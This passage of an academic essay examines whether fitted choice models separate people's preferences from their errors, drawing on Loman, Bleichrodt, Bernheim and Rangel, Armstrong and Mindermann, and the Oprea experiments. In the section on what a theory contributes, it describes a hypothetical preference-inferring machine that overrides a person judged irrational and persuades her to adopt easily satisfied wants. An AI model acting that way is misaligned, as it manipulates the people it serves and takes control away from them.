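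Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, study a similar situation in physical models, where researchers know how a system works but not how its states produce the measurements. They prove general results on when data can and can't determine the unknown map. A noise rule plays the same part as this map in a theory of choice, since it turns unobservable values into recorded choices. Neural prospect theory assumes the logistic rule, and choices13k includes gambles with several prizes, so both the rule and these gambles help determine the theory's two curves.

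Loss aversion also trades off against probability weighting. When a person faces an even chance of winning or losing, whether she accepts depends on λ × w⁻(0.5)/w⁺(0.5), where λ is her loss aversion and w⁻ and w⁺ are the weighting curves for losses and gains. With the 1992 medians this product is 2.43. Someone with a λ of 2.43 who weights the two outcomes equally would therefore accept the same even-chance bets as someone with a λ of 2.25 who gives the loss slightly more weight.

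### When the model leaves out a habit

A parameter estimate can also be wrong because the theory lacks a mechanism and there is no residual to make up for it. Someone who returns to the same café after two bad lunches may be giving those lunches little weight, or she may be returning out of habit. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, examined whether fitting models of learning from rewards can lead researchers to mistake one for the other.

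Many such models have separate learning rates for outcomes that are better than expected (α⁺) and worse than expected (α⁻). Studies often find that α⁺ is larger, which researchers interpret as a bias toward good news. Suppose, however, that a person learns equally from both, with a learning rate α of 0.5, and also tends to repeat her last choice. Two options start with a value of 0, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If η is 2 and the habit adds 1 to the log odds of repeating, then

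after a win: log odds = 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, so she repeats 88% of the time

after a loss: log odds = −2 × 0.5 + 1 = 0, so she repeats 50% of the time

A model with the same η but no habit can match these rates only if α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 0. It would describe a person who learns equally from good and bad news as someone who fully accepts good news and ignores bad news.

Sugawara and Katahira found the same distortion in simulations of longer tasks. They simulated learners with a habit and equal learning rates for good and bad news, and fitting a model without the habit falsely indicated a clear bias toward good news. When they instead simulated learners with a good-news bias and no habit, fitting a model with a habit and only one learning rate falsely indicated a habit. A model with both mechanisms recovered the true values in each case.

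They then recruited 143 people online for each of two versions of a task with pairs of symbols that won or lost points. In the version that showed only the outcome of the chosen symbol, fitting the model without a habit gave a significant good-news bias. Adding a habit that depends only on the last choice reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias disappeared when the habit could depend on several earlier choices (p = 0.59).

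The two older data sets gave opposite results when reanalyzed. One, from 20 people, had been evidence for a good-news bias, but most of that bias vanished once the model included a longer habit. The other, from 16 people, showed stronger learning from bad news, which persisted in the combined model, where the estimated habit was close to zero. Both samples are small, but they show that an omitted habit doesn't explain every difference in learning rates.

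A neural network could model the missing habit without anyone guessing how many earlier choices matter. To keep α⁺ and α⁻ interpretable, the network would have to receive only past choices, while the theory received the rewards. Even then the separation would be imperfect, because past choices carry information about past rewards. If the network also received the rewards, it could account for all the learning, and the data would no longer determine either learning rate.

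## Arguments: which fitted component is a preference and which is an error

Suppose a researcher knows a person's utility curve, weighting curve and loss aversion exactly. She still has to decide which of them describe what the person wants, and her decision changes the advice. With the 1992 median parameters, prospect theory values a 5% chance of $100 at about $10. If she treats the probability weighting as a bias and removes it, the gamble is worth only about $3.30. If she also treats the curvature of the utility function as a bias, the gamble is worth its expected value, $5. A $4 ticket is therefore worth buying under the full model, not worth buying if she corrects only the weighting, and worth buying if she corrects both.

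Loss aversion doesn't affect a gamble that can only win, but it matters for a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $50.

| What counts as the person's preference | Value of a 5% chance of $100 | Coin toss, win $100 or lose $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the fitted model | $10 | Refuse |
| Utility curve and loss aversion | $3.30 | Refuse |
| Utility curve only | $3.30 | Accept |
| Money at face value | $5 | Accept |

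Better predictions can't settle which row is right, because all four start from the same fitted model and forecast the same choices.

### Correcting a client's answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, treat only the utility curve as a preference. They keep expected utility as the standard for a good decision and use prospect theory to describe how people answer questions about gambles. Decision analysts ask such questions to find out a client's utilities. They traditionally assume that she follows expected utility when she answers, so they get her utilities wrong if she doesn't.

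Suppose a client says that a 50% chance of $100 is worth $37 to her. An analyst who assumes expected utility concludes that $37 has half the utility of $100, which implies a utility curve of about x^0.70. With that curve, a 5% chance of $100 is worth only $1.40. An analyst who knows that she gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 infers x^0.88 instead, and values the 5% chance at $3.30. Both analysts recommend decisions by expected utility, but only the second accounts for her probability weighting when inferring her utility curve.

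Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction on two standard ways of measuring utility. In one, people state the sure amount they find as good as a gamble. In the other, they state the odds that would make a gamble as good as a sure amount. The two methods should give the same utilities but usually don't, and the correction removed the discrepancies. This is good evidence that the curves describe how people answer, but weaker evidence that the weights are errors, since a real taste for long shots would also affect the two kinds of answers differently.

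The correction is meant for cases where nobody can question the client again. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who criticize the method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers, resets probability weighting and loss aversion to the values that expected utility requires, and chooses a treatment using the fitted utility function. Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather interview the patient and ask her to reconsider, but they defend the method as the best available when a decision can't wait for better data. They also admit that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

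### Losses that hurt

The argument for treating loss aversion as a preference is that if losing $50 hurts a client more than winning $50 pleases her, an adviser who ignores the difference will recommend bets that make her unhappy. The argument against is that she may overestimate the pain in advance, or feel it only because someone described the outcome as a loss. Her refusal of a coin toss to win or lose $50 is consistent with both explanations.

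Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, leave open whether reference dependence is a preference or an error. They make it an explicit judgment in the model, work out a policy's effects under each answer, and check whether the answer matters. Their example is retirement in Germany, where unusually many people retire at exactly the official normal age. In the simplest version of the model, working past that age feels like a loss of leisure, so people stop working earlier than they otherwise would.

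Raising the normal retirement age by a year helps people whether loss aversion is a bias or a real feeling. If it is a bias, the later date leads them to retire closer to the age that is best for them. If it is a real feeling, they benefit because the same retirement date now compares better with the normal one. The effect of a larger pension for people who work longer depends on which it is. A large bonus corrects a mistake if loss aversion is a bias, but if the feeling is real, it pushes people into working longer than they should.

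The result for the first reform depends on the form of the model. In their 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold point out that the simple version, taken at face value, implies that the normal retirement age should be as high as possible. If people also dislike falling short of a reference level of consumption, raising the age can eventually become harmful.

The same check works for gambles. Every row of the table favors accepting a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $30, so a program could recommend that bet without knowing whether loss aversion is an error. Once the possible loss reached about $40, the program would have to decide that question.

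### Relying on choices that don't conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base a welfare standard on the same kind of agreement, but between choices instead of theories. They describe each choice by the available options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that can affect the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to welfare, such as the wording or the time of day. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition. The standard ranks x above y in such cases and leaves other pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that any standard that makes finer distinctions must overrule some choice.

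In a well-known experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug asked for $7.12 to sell it. For a person with both valuations, the standard ranks the mug above $2 and below $8 but does not rank it against $5.

Bernheim and Rangel think the question of which fitted component is the real preference has no answer and doesn't need one. They treat utility functions as tools for predicting choices. A function fitted to choices only restates them, so it can't resolve a conflict among them. On this view, a hybrid's learned curves can help forecast what someone would choose in a new situation, but normative judgments should be based on the forecast choices rather than the curves.

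Choice noise makes the standard hard to apply. Under the logistic rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, and even a rare choice makes a comparison ambiguous, so the standard, applied literally, would never rank any two options. A researcher could first discard the rare choices as slips, and Bernheim and Rangel do allow her to remove choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but she would then be deciding again what counts as an error.

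They concede that choice data can't always justify discarding a choice. If someone picks fruit for next week but cake when the moment comes, one economist might discard the later choice as a lapse of self-control, and another might discard the earlier one as too detached from the pleasure of eating. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone can't resolve the dispute, and would keep both choices.

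### Is there a rational person beneath the errors?

Infante and colleagues object to subtracting errors from people's choices to recover their preferences, which they call preference purification. In their view, it assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that psychological processes distort the agent's choices. Psychologists have offered explanations for the distortions, but none for why people would have such an agent.

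Their main example is the Allais paradox. In one choice, a person decides between $500,000 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, she decides between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the sure $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. Expected utility can't explain both, because the first requires $2.5 million to have less than 1.1 times the utility of $500,000, and the second requires more than 1.1 times. Cumulative prospect theory can, because the 1992 curve gives the step from 99% to certainty about ten times the weight of the step from 10% to 11%. With that curve, any utility ratio between about 1.05 and 1.47 produces both choices.

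The correction of Bleichrodt and colleagues treats the bent probability-weighting curve as a reasoning error, and Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. Someone who has just read that the chance of getting nothing is 1% would say 1% if asked. She would be making an error if she tried to calculate expected utilities and mistook the decision weights for probabilities, but hardly anyone reasons like that. The fitted model shows only that she chooses as if she held false beliefs.

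The same goes for the weight of 0.13 on a stated 5% chance. It is hard to argue that the buyer believes the odds are one in eight when one in twenty is printed on the ticket. But this argument rules out only a false belief. She may know the odds and still respond to them in a way she would regret, because it is hard to imagine a one-in-twenty chance of winning in proportion to its size.

Infante and colleagues also discuss Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Economists who want to know Joe's true preference ask what he would choose with unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a Joe who has all three but the same feelings. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. He still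 feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. If so, Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Choosing a dominated gamble, which the mixture of theories handles with a fixed error rate, is a similar case. For everything else, they suggest calling the procedure regularization. The physician makes the patient's answers consistent because she needs them to be consistent to make a decision, but she doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted.

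*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. A purified preference then belongs to a consistent version of the person, not to a flawless reasoner inside her head. This answers the psychological objection, but many different preferences can be consistent. Expected utility values the 5% chance of $100 at $3.30 with the curve x^0.88 and at $10 with x^1.30. Both valuations are consistent, so someone has to decide which of her original choices the consistent version should keep.

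*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two axioms. The first requires that a person's welfare ranking not depend on context. The second, consumer sovereignty, in effect lets her choices determine the ranking. The axioms conflict when her choices depend on context. Bleichrodt and colleagues give up some consumer sovereignty to keep the ranking consistent across contexts, while Sugden has proposed a standard that values people's opportunities to choose and doesn't refer to their preferences.

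### Behavior doesn't determine goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general argument that explains why these disputes last. They come from research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out a person's goals from her behavior. They describe a person by two unknowns:

π = p(R)

The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns these values into behavior and contains all of a person's biases. The resulting policy π lists what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation or better-chosen gambles can't help. Every reward function is still consistent with π, because for any R there is some planner that produces π. The simplest is one that returns π whatever R is.

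Three extreme solutions fit anybody, including the woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday:

- She wants nothing, and her planner carries out π like a habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, and she always takes the action with the highest reward. None of her choices is a mistake.
- She wants to avoid everything she does. Her reward is −1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward. All of her choices are mistakes.

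A fourth solution reverses both parts of the sensible description of her. Under the logistic rule, for example, changing the sign of every utility and of η leaves each probability the same. The reversed model describes a person who hates money and reliably picks the option she likes less. Researchers never report this result because they require η to be positive, which is an assumption about people that no record of choices could refute.

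An assistant that acts on the wrong solution can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier proof to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behavior makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but that rule doesn't single out the sensible pair here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair (p, R) that fits can generate π with one more short instruction, "apply p to R", so no such pair can be much shorter than π itself. The extreme solutions need only π and a few extra lines, so they are almost as short as possible. Reversing the signs also takes only a few symbols, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple. Counting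 the program's running time as well doesn't help, since the planner that ignores R runs as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would rule out the three extremes, but other strange solutions could divide the complexity evenly, for example by treating her as acting from habit in half of all situations and as wanting exactly what she does in the other half.

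The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the extreme ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of someone's biases needs many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a complicated description may still be the shortest one. If a brain really worked by applying a planner to a set of goals, a program that did the same might be the shortest way to generate the behavior, and the extreme solutions would be longer. Physicists could similarly replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and few of them worry about it.

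This reply doesn't help with the reversed pair. The two versions differ by only a few symbols, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. The reply also relies on the brain being divided into goals and a planner, which may not be true.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the point more briefly, arguing that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behavior does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else. In the table of valuations, the four rows share one fitted model and therefore the same behavior, so the missing information is which row to use.

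### What a theory contributes to a hybrid

A plain network may predict that 60% of people will take a gamble, but only a theory divides that prediction into a utility curve, a weighting curve and a noise parameter, so that someone can accept one part as a preference and reject another as an error. Rejecting a part requires a standard from outside the theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues use expected utility as their standard of good decisions. A program that instead took BEAST's expected-value term as the person's aim would treat everything else in BEAST as error and value the $100 gamble at $5.

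A neural residual is harder to classify. Suppose it learns the $4 by which the median student's valuation of the $100 gamble in 1992 exceeded prospect theory's prediction. The positions above don't settle whether that $4 is a preference or an error, because they apply only to components that have a meaning, such as the pain of a loss. A program that drops the residual treats the $4 as an error, and one that keeps it treats the $4 as a preference. The designer may have made this choice without noticing when deciding which terms to pass to the part of the program that gives advice.

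*Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes two reasons for describing someone in terms of goals. One is to predict what she will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. The other is to find out what would satisfy her. Prediction contests and transfer tests measure only success at prediction.

The classification also affects when a program may overrule someone. Steering her into the coin toss helps her if her loss aversion is an error, but manipulates her if it is a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that served a person's inferred goals as well as possible would take control away from her whenever it inferred that she was being irrational. It might also score higher by changing what she wants. Suppose it assigns a small probability to her really wanting something easy to supply, once persuaded to want it. Persuading her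 then has the higher expected score if the new want is easy enough to satisfy and satisfying it interferes little with her existing goals.

### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions about goals and planning, which they call normative assumptions, will be enough to infer the rest from data. One such assumption is that people prefer more money to less and better odds of a prize to worse. Infante and colleagues describe a method by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin that starts from roughly this assumption and infers people's beliefs from their bets. If the bets imply odds that differ from the real ones, the method treats the difference as a mistake.

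These assumptions eliminate the absurd solutions. If a person prefers more money to less, she can't hate money or want nothing. But all four rows of the table satisfy the assumptions, because each places a higher value on a bigger prize or a better chance. Weak assumptions therefore keep a program from disastrous mistakes but don't let it determine whether a $4 ticket is a good buy. Assuming that the real odds are the right ones doesn't help either, since the buyer knows the odds and the dispute is about how much they should matter to her.

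Assuming that people make as few mistakes as possible would select the whole fitted model and its $10 from the four rows, because only noise counts as a mistake in that row. Taken further, the assumption would select the solution in which she wants exactly what she does and so makes no mistakes.

Another reply is that if nearly everyone weights probabilities along the same curve, a program can estimate that curve from many people's choices and remove its effect from an individual's. But common tastes would also produce a common curve. A more promising basis is that people often agree about which of other people's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behavior alone. A program could learn these assumptions by asking people.

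People agree least about what counts as an error in the cases where a program would most need their agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently. A program trained on one group's judgments of error would apply that group's standards to everyone else.

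Evidence other than choices might also help tell preferences from errors. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want to win and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his manner that he has the better cards. Her call fits both explanations, but evidence of how she decides could distinguish them. If she wants to win, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good. If she wants Bob to win, she estimates her chances from his behavior and calls if they are bad.

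This works only if the observer knows what each step in her head represents. Even a computer program's labels can be wrong, and brains have no labels. Hybrid models have a milder form of the same problem. In the reward-learning model, the part still called "value" turned out to compute something else. Reports of well-being are not a simple substitute. Bernheim sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly, and Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

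The remaining option is to ask the person to think again, as Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend. Her second answer is one more choice, and Bernheim and Rangel's standard would give it no priority over the first. Giving it priority requires assuming that people choose better after an explanation than before one. That is milder than assuming that a particular curve is an error, and it lets the person decide what to correct.

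Reflecting on inconsistent choices doesn't guarantee a single answer. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory the Allais paradox violates, at first made the paradoxical choices himself. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 numbered tickets and saw that only the first 11 tickets made a difference in either choice. With those tickets alone, both problems became a choice between $500,000 for sure and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure amount, so he switched from a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000 and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third inclination and let it overrule one of the other two. If he had trusted his original choice of the 10% gamble most, he would have given up the sure $500,000 instead.

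## Experiments on whether biases are preferences or mistakes

Savage changed his mind about the Allais gambles after rewriting them in another form, but no outside standard could show that his second answer was better than his first. A task that looks like a gamble but has a correct answer provides such a standard. If people's errors on this task follow the pattern prospect theory describes, the same pattern in real gambles may be a mistake too.

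### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described gambles as sets of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 empty. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box drawn at random, which is a 10% chance of $25. In the other version, called a deterministic mirror, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $2.50. Both versions have the same boxes and arithmetic, but the mirror has no risk, so a taste for risk can't change what it is worth.

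In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts. Ten of the 12 sets of boxes had a gain or loss of $25 in 10% to 90% of the boxes. In the other two, which tested loss aversion, half of the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15, and participants stated how large the gain in the other half had to be for them to prefer the set to nothing.

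People overvalued the 10% chance of $25 and undervalued the 90% chance, as prospect theory predicts, and they did almost the same with the mirrors. The pattern for gains and losses was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. On average, people rejected a mirror with 50 boxes of −$10 and 50 boxes of $12, although it pays a sure $1. People whose valuations were further from expected value in the lotteries also tended to be further from it in the mirrors (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14% of participants showed the prospect theory pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as would be expected if the pattern came purely from risk preferences.

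The result held in several variations. Making the arithmetic easier hardly changed it. Among 113 students playing for five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker both with and without risk. In this group, the pattern in the mirrors was 82% as strong as in the risky version for gains and losses, and 54% as strong for loss aversion. Switching to another standard method of asking for valuations changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

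A network with prospect theory's architecture, trained on the mirror valuations, would learn a bent weighting curve and a λ above 1, even though mirrors involve no chance and the ones people turned down would not have lost them money. Oprea concludes that these anomalies are little evidence about tastes and that welfare analysis should ignore them. A program that followed this advice would use the amounts of money and the odds as stated. The experiment can't show how much of the error comes from the weighting curve and how much from the utility curve, because each of the ten sets had a single prize, and in such gambles a change in one curve can offset a change in the other.

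### Did people understand the boxes?

The main objection is that many participants thought the mirrors were lotteries. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

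Uri Simonsohn gives more detail on the blog Data Colada. About 21% of the participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He argues that careless answers on a list of amounts imitate prospect theory. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, and four people in five value the 10% chance at exactly $2.50 while the fifth switches at a random row. Random switches average $12.50, so the group's mean is

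0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

With money at face value, that is a decision weight of 0.18 on a 10% chance, close to the 0.19 of the 1992 curve. For a 90% chance, the mean is $20.50, a weight of 0.82. A hybrid trained on these averages would learn a curve that overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, although nobody in the group distorts probabilities. The median answer for the 10% chance is still $2.50, so the choice between means and medians matters here.

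Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that most of the reversal comes from using the median. Among the same error-free participants, mean valuations of mirrors still depart from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task he analyzed, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains about as strong. He adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Three questions could reveal whether someone had confused the two payment rules, and only 10% of participants gave answers consistent with that confusion on all three. Participants who made more errors also showed more of the pattern in lotteries, so he thinks the errors mostly reflect low effort.

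The means and medians are compatible because most careful people may value mirrors correctly while a minority misses in one direction. It is unclear whether that minority uses a shortcut that resembles prospect theory or answers carelessly. Oprea points out that about 75% of departures from expected value go in prospect theory's direction, but random answers would produce a similar share. On a list from $0 to $25, nine in ten random answers are too high for a 10% chance, and three in four for a 25% chance. Carelessness could also produce the correlation, because a person who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors.

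Direct choices between a gamble and a sure amount avoid this problem, since random answers push choice rates toward 50%. The evidence conflicts. According to Data Colada, George Wu found that people took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones in lotteries but not in mirrors, though only half took the 10% gamble. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical.

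In his reply, Oprea also says that the rate of mistakes in mirrors is not a measure of the rate in lotteries, and that he never claimed the two were the same. His data therefore can't be used to isolate a preference by fitting one weighting curve to the mirrors and subtracting it from the curve for lotteries. He claims only that people probably rely to some extent on the same kind of shortcut in lotteries as in mirrors.

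### A larger test with riskless tasks

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting mistakes, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew the chooser's aims and could optimize perfectly would choose differently.

In one problem, a person chooses between a sure $14 and a 50% chance of $30. In another version, the chance of winning each amount is divided by five, so the choice is between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's expected value in half of the problems and a dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safe option half the time. The researchers tested whether people chose the safe option more often than that. They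 also looked for the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when both chances are scaled down, which violates the independence axiom.

In the matching riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate from a formula such as 50% × $30. Before each choice, some of the 999 people in the main experiment filled in a table with the odds and payment for each ticket color. The table and later reminders that no risk was involved affected the two kinds of task very differently.

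| Condition | Gambles: safe option chosen | Gambles: common ratio effect | Riskless: "safe" option chosen | Riskless: common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Table before choosing | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Oprea's payment rule | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's payment rule with reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

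In the first row, choices in the riskless tasks resemble choices in the gambles, much as in Oprea's data. The resemblance fades in the other rows, while behavior in the gambles barely changes. The tables that people filled in suggest why. In 12% of the riskless tasks, the table described a gamble, and people took the "safe" option in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the others. So people who mistook the task for a gamble seem to have applied their ordinary attitude to risk. This is the reverse of the explanation that a shared error produces both patterns.

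If comprehension errors only identified people who make little effort, people without such errors should show weaker patterns in the gambles, but Bernheim and colleagues found slightly stronger ones. In the experiment with Oprea's payment rule, people with no errors took the safe option 81% of the time in gambles and 49% in the riskless tasks, compared with 75% and 58% for people with errors. Bernheim and colleagues note that Oprea, by contrast, finds somewhat stronger patterns in gambles among people with errors.

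Even with better instructions, including Oprea's payment rule and the reminder, people picked the smaller amount in the riskless tasks 27% of the time, but these mistakes were no longer biased toward the "safe" option. This kind of error belongs in a hybrid's noise term, because it makes choices less accurate without bending either curve.

There is no sign in the tables for the gambles that misreading causes the bias. People filled in 11% of the tables incorrectly. They chose the safe option 75% of the time after a correct table and 67% after an incorrect one. The common ratio effect was also larger after a correct table, at 15 points compared with 8. A hybrid fitted only to choices with correct tables would therefore learn slightly more risk aversion than one fitted to all choices.

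That is weaker than evidence that the curves are preferences. In the riskless tasks, where the right answer is known, the tables missed about a quarter of the choices in which people took the smaller amount. They probably miss more in gambles, which are easier to misunderstand. The study also provides no evidence about loss aversion, because all the prizes were gains, and little about the taste for long shots, because the common ratio effect was almost absent at low odds.

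### Cognitive uncertainty

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's doubt about whether her own answer is the best one for her. They found that people with more cognitive uncertainty show stronger probability weighting, because their answers change less when the stated odds change. In later work, Enke and colleagues asked people how certain they were, in percent, that an option was their best decision given their preferences and the information they had.

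A simple formula shows how doubt could bend the curve. Suppose an unsure person moves each probability a share s of the way toward 50%:

w(p) = (1 − s)p + 0.5s

If s is 0.18, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, as in the 1992 curve, and a 95% chance gets 0.87. If s is zero, the weights equal the probabilities. In a hybrid model, a network could predict s from reported uncertainty, and a program could then set s to zero when it gives advice. Setting s to zero treats the entire difference between the weights and the probabilities as error, which is justified only if low certainty means the person thinks she may have chosen badly.

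Bernheim and colleagues tested whether low confidence marks mistakes and found that it often doesn't for gambles. They asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. In choices between a gamble and a sure amount, people were more confident when they took the sure amount (a correlation of 0.30). About 11% of choices had a rating below 50. In these, people chose the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest, and the common ratio effect reversed, from +19 points to −15. If low confidence marked mistakes, the mistake would be taking risks rather than avoiding them.

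To find out what people meant, the researchers asked 600 others to rate eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. They taught each reason with an example about a man choosing between two social events, and 83% of participants then classified at least three of four test cases correctly. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that imply a possibly faulty decision, such as not understanding the options or using a doubtful shortcut, came top for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of choices in the riskless tasks. In a second group of 349 people, who answered Enke and colleagues' version of the question, the share for risky choices was higher, at 38%.

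Low confidence therefore means something different in a gamble than in a task with a right answer. A woman who buys a lottery ticket may report low confidence because she expects to lose, even if she would happily buy it again. Bernheim and colleagues also found that low confidence went with stronger responses to changes in the gambles and weaker responses in the riskless tasks. Only the riskless result fits a formula in which doubt flattens the curve. They note that their findings don't contradict correlations between low confidence and weaker responses in other settings, since such a correlation can hold even if low confidence isn't an admission of error.

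### Letting people revise

In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen, who also worked on the 2026 study, and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between gambles. When participants' choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change either the choices or their decision to follow the rule. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

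How a person resolves a conflict between her choices and a rule is better evidence about the weighting curve than a report of low confidence, because it identifies the particular choice and the standard she wants to apply to it. If she endorses independence and then gives up a common ratio reversal, she has rejected the bend in the curve that produced it. If she keeps the reversal and drops independence, the bend looks more like a preference. A revision is weaker evidence about the utility curve, because independence allows any curve for money, including one that leads a person to turn down every fair gamble.

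Revisions are imperfect evidence too, because people may follow a rule only because an experimenter has drawn attention to it. Bernheim and colleagues list violations of such rules, reversals and dominated choices among the broad symptoms of faulty decisions, and say that all have limitations as tests.

### What the noise term absorbs

The usual logistic rule gives a person one noise parameter η for every problem, so it treats two choices with the same difference in value as equally hard. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose a theory in which comparisons are easier when the options are more similar feature by feature and when one comes closer to dominating the other. For example, a 90% chance of $25 is worth 90 cents more on average than either a 90% chance of $24 or a sure $21.60. The first comparison is easy because the odds are the same and only the prizes differ, while the second requires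 weighing a higher prize against certainty.

If money counts at face value, a hybrid with a single η would predict the same choice rate for both pairs. If nearly everyone got the first pair right and many people took the sure amount in the second, the hybrid could fit the data only by changing the shape of its utility or weighting curve. Some of what looked like dislike of risk would then be due to the difficulty of the comparison. If η depended on that difficulty, the model could attribute this part to noise. It could also attribute too much to noise, since people who dislike risk would produce the same choice rates.

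Repeated choices help to measure noise. In the 2026 study, 1,614 pairs of problems differed only in the sure amount, which was a dollar above the gamble's expected value in one and a dollar below in the other. In 6% of the pairs, people took the gamble when the sure amount was higher and refused it when the sure amount was lower. A fixed taste for money can't explain these reversals. Someone who guessed both times would make one a quarter of the time, so the 6% is consistent with guessers giving at most about 24% of the answers, close to the 28% that Thomas and colleagues estimated for choices13k. The tables that people filled in identified only a quarter of the reversals, so checking whether people understand a problem won't remove most of the noise.

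However, not all variation is carelessness. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and found persistent variation that neither task difficulty nor mental load explains. The variation was systematically related to conflicts between conspicuous features, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes. If some people deliberately vary their answers when two features favor different options, η partly describes how they want to choose, and a program that "corrected" the variation would always pick one option for someone who preferred a mixture.

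### Training on more than choices

In principle, researchers could train a hybrid on any of these measurements as well as on choices. For example, a network could predict both a choice and the person's confidence in it, or a first answer and its revision. So far, they have used some of the measurements mainly as checks, as Eckstein and colleagues, and Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, did with response times. The networks that estimate the drift diffusion model's parameters are trained on response times, but these come from simulated people.

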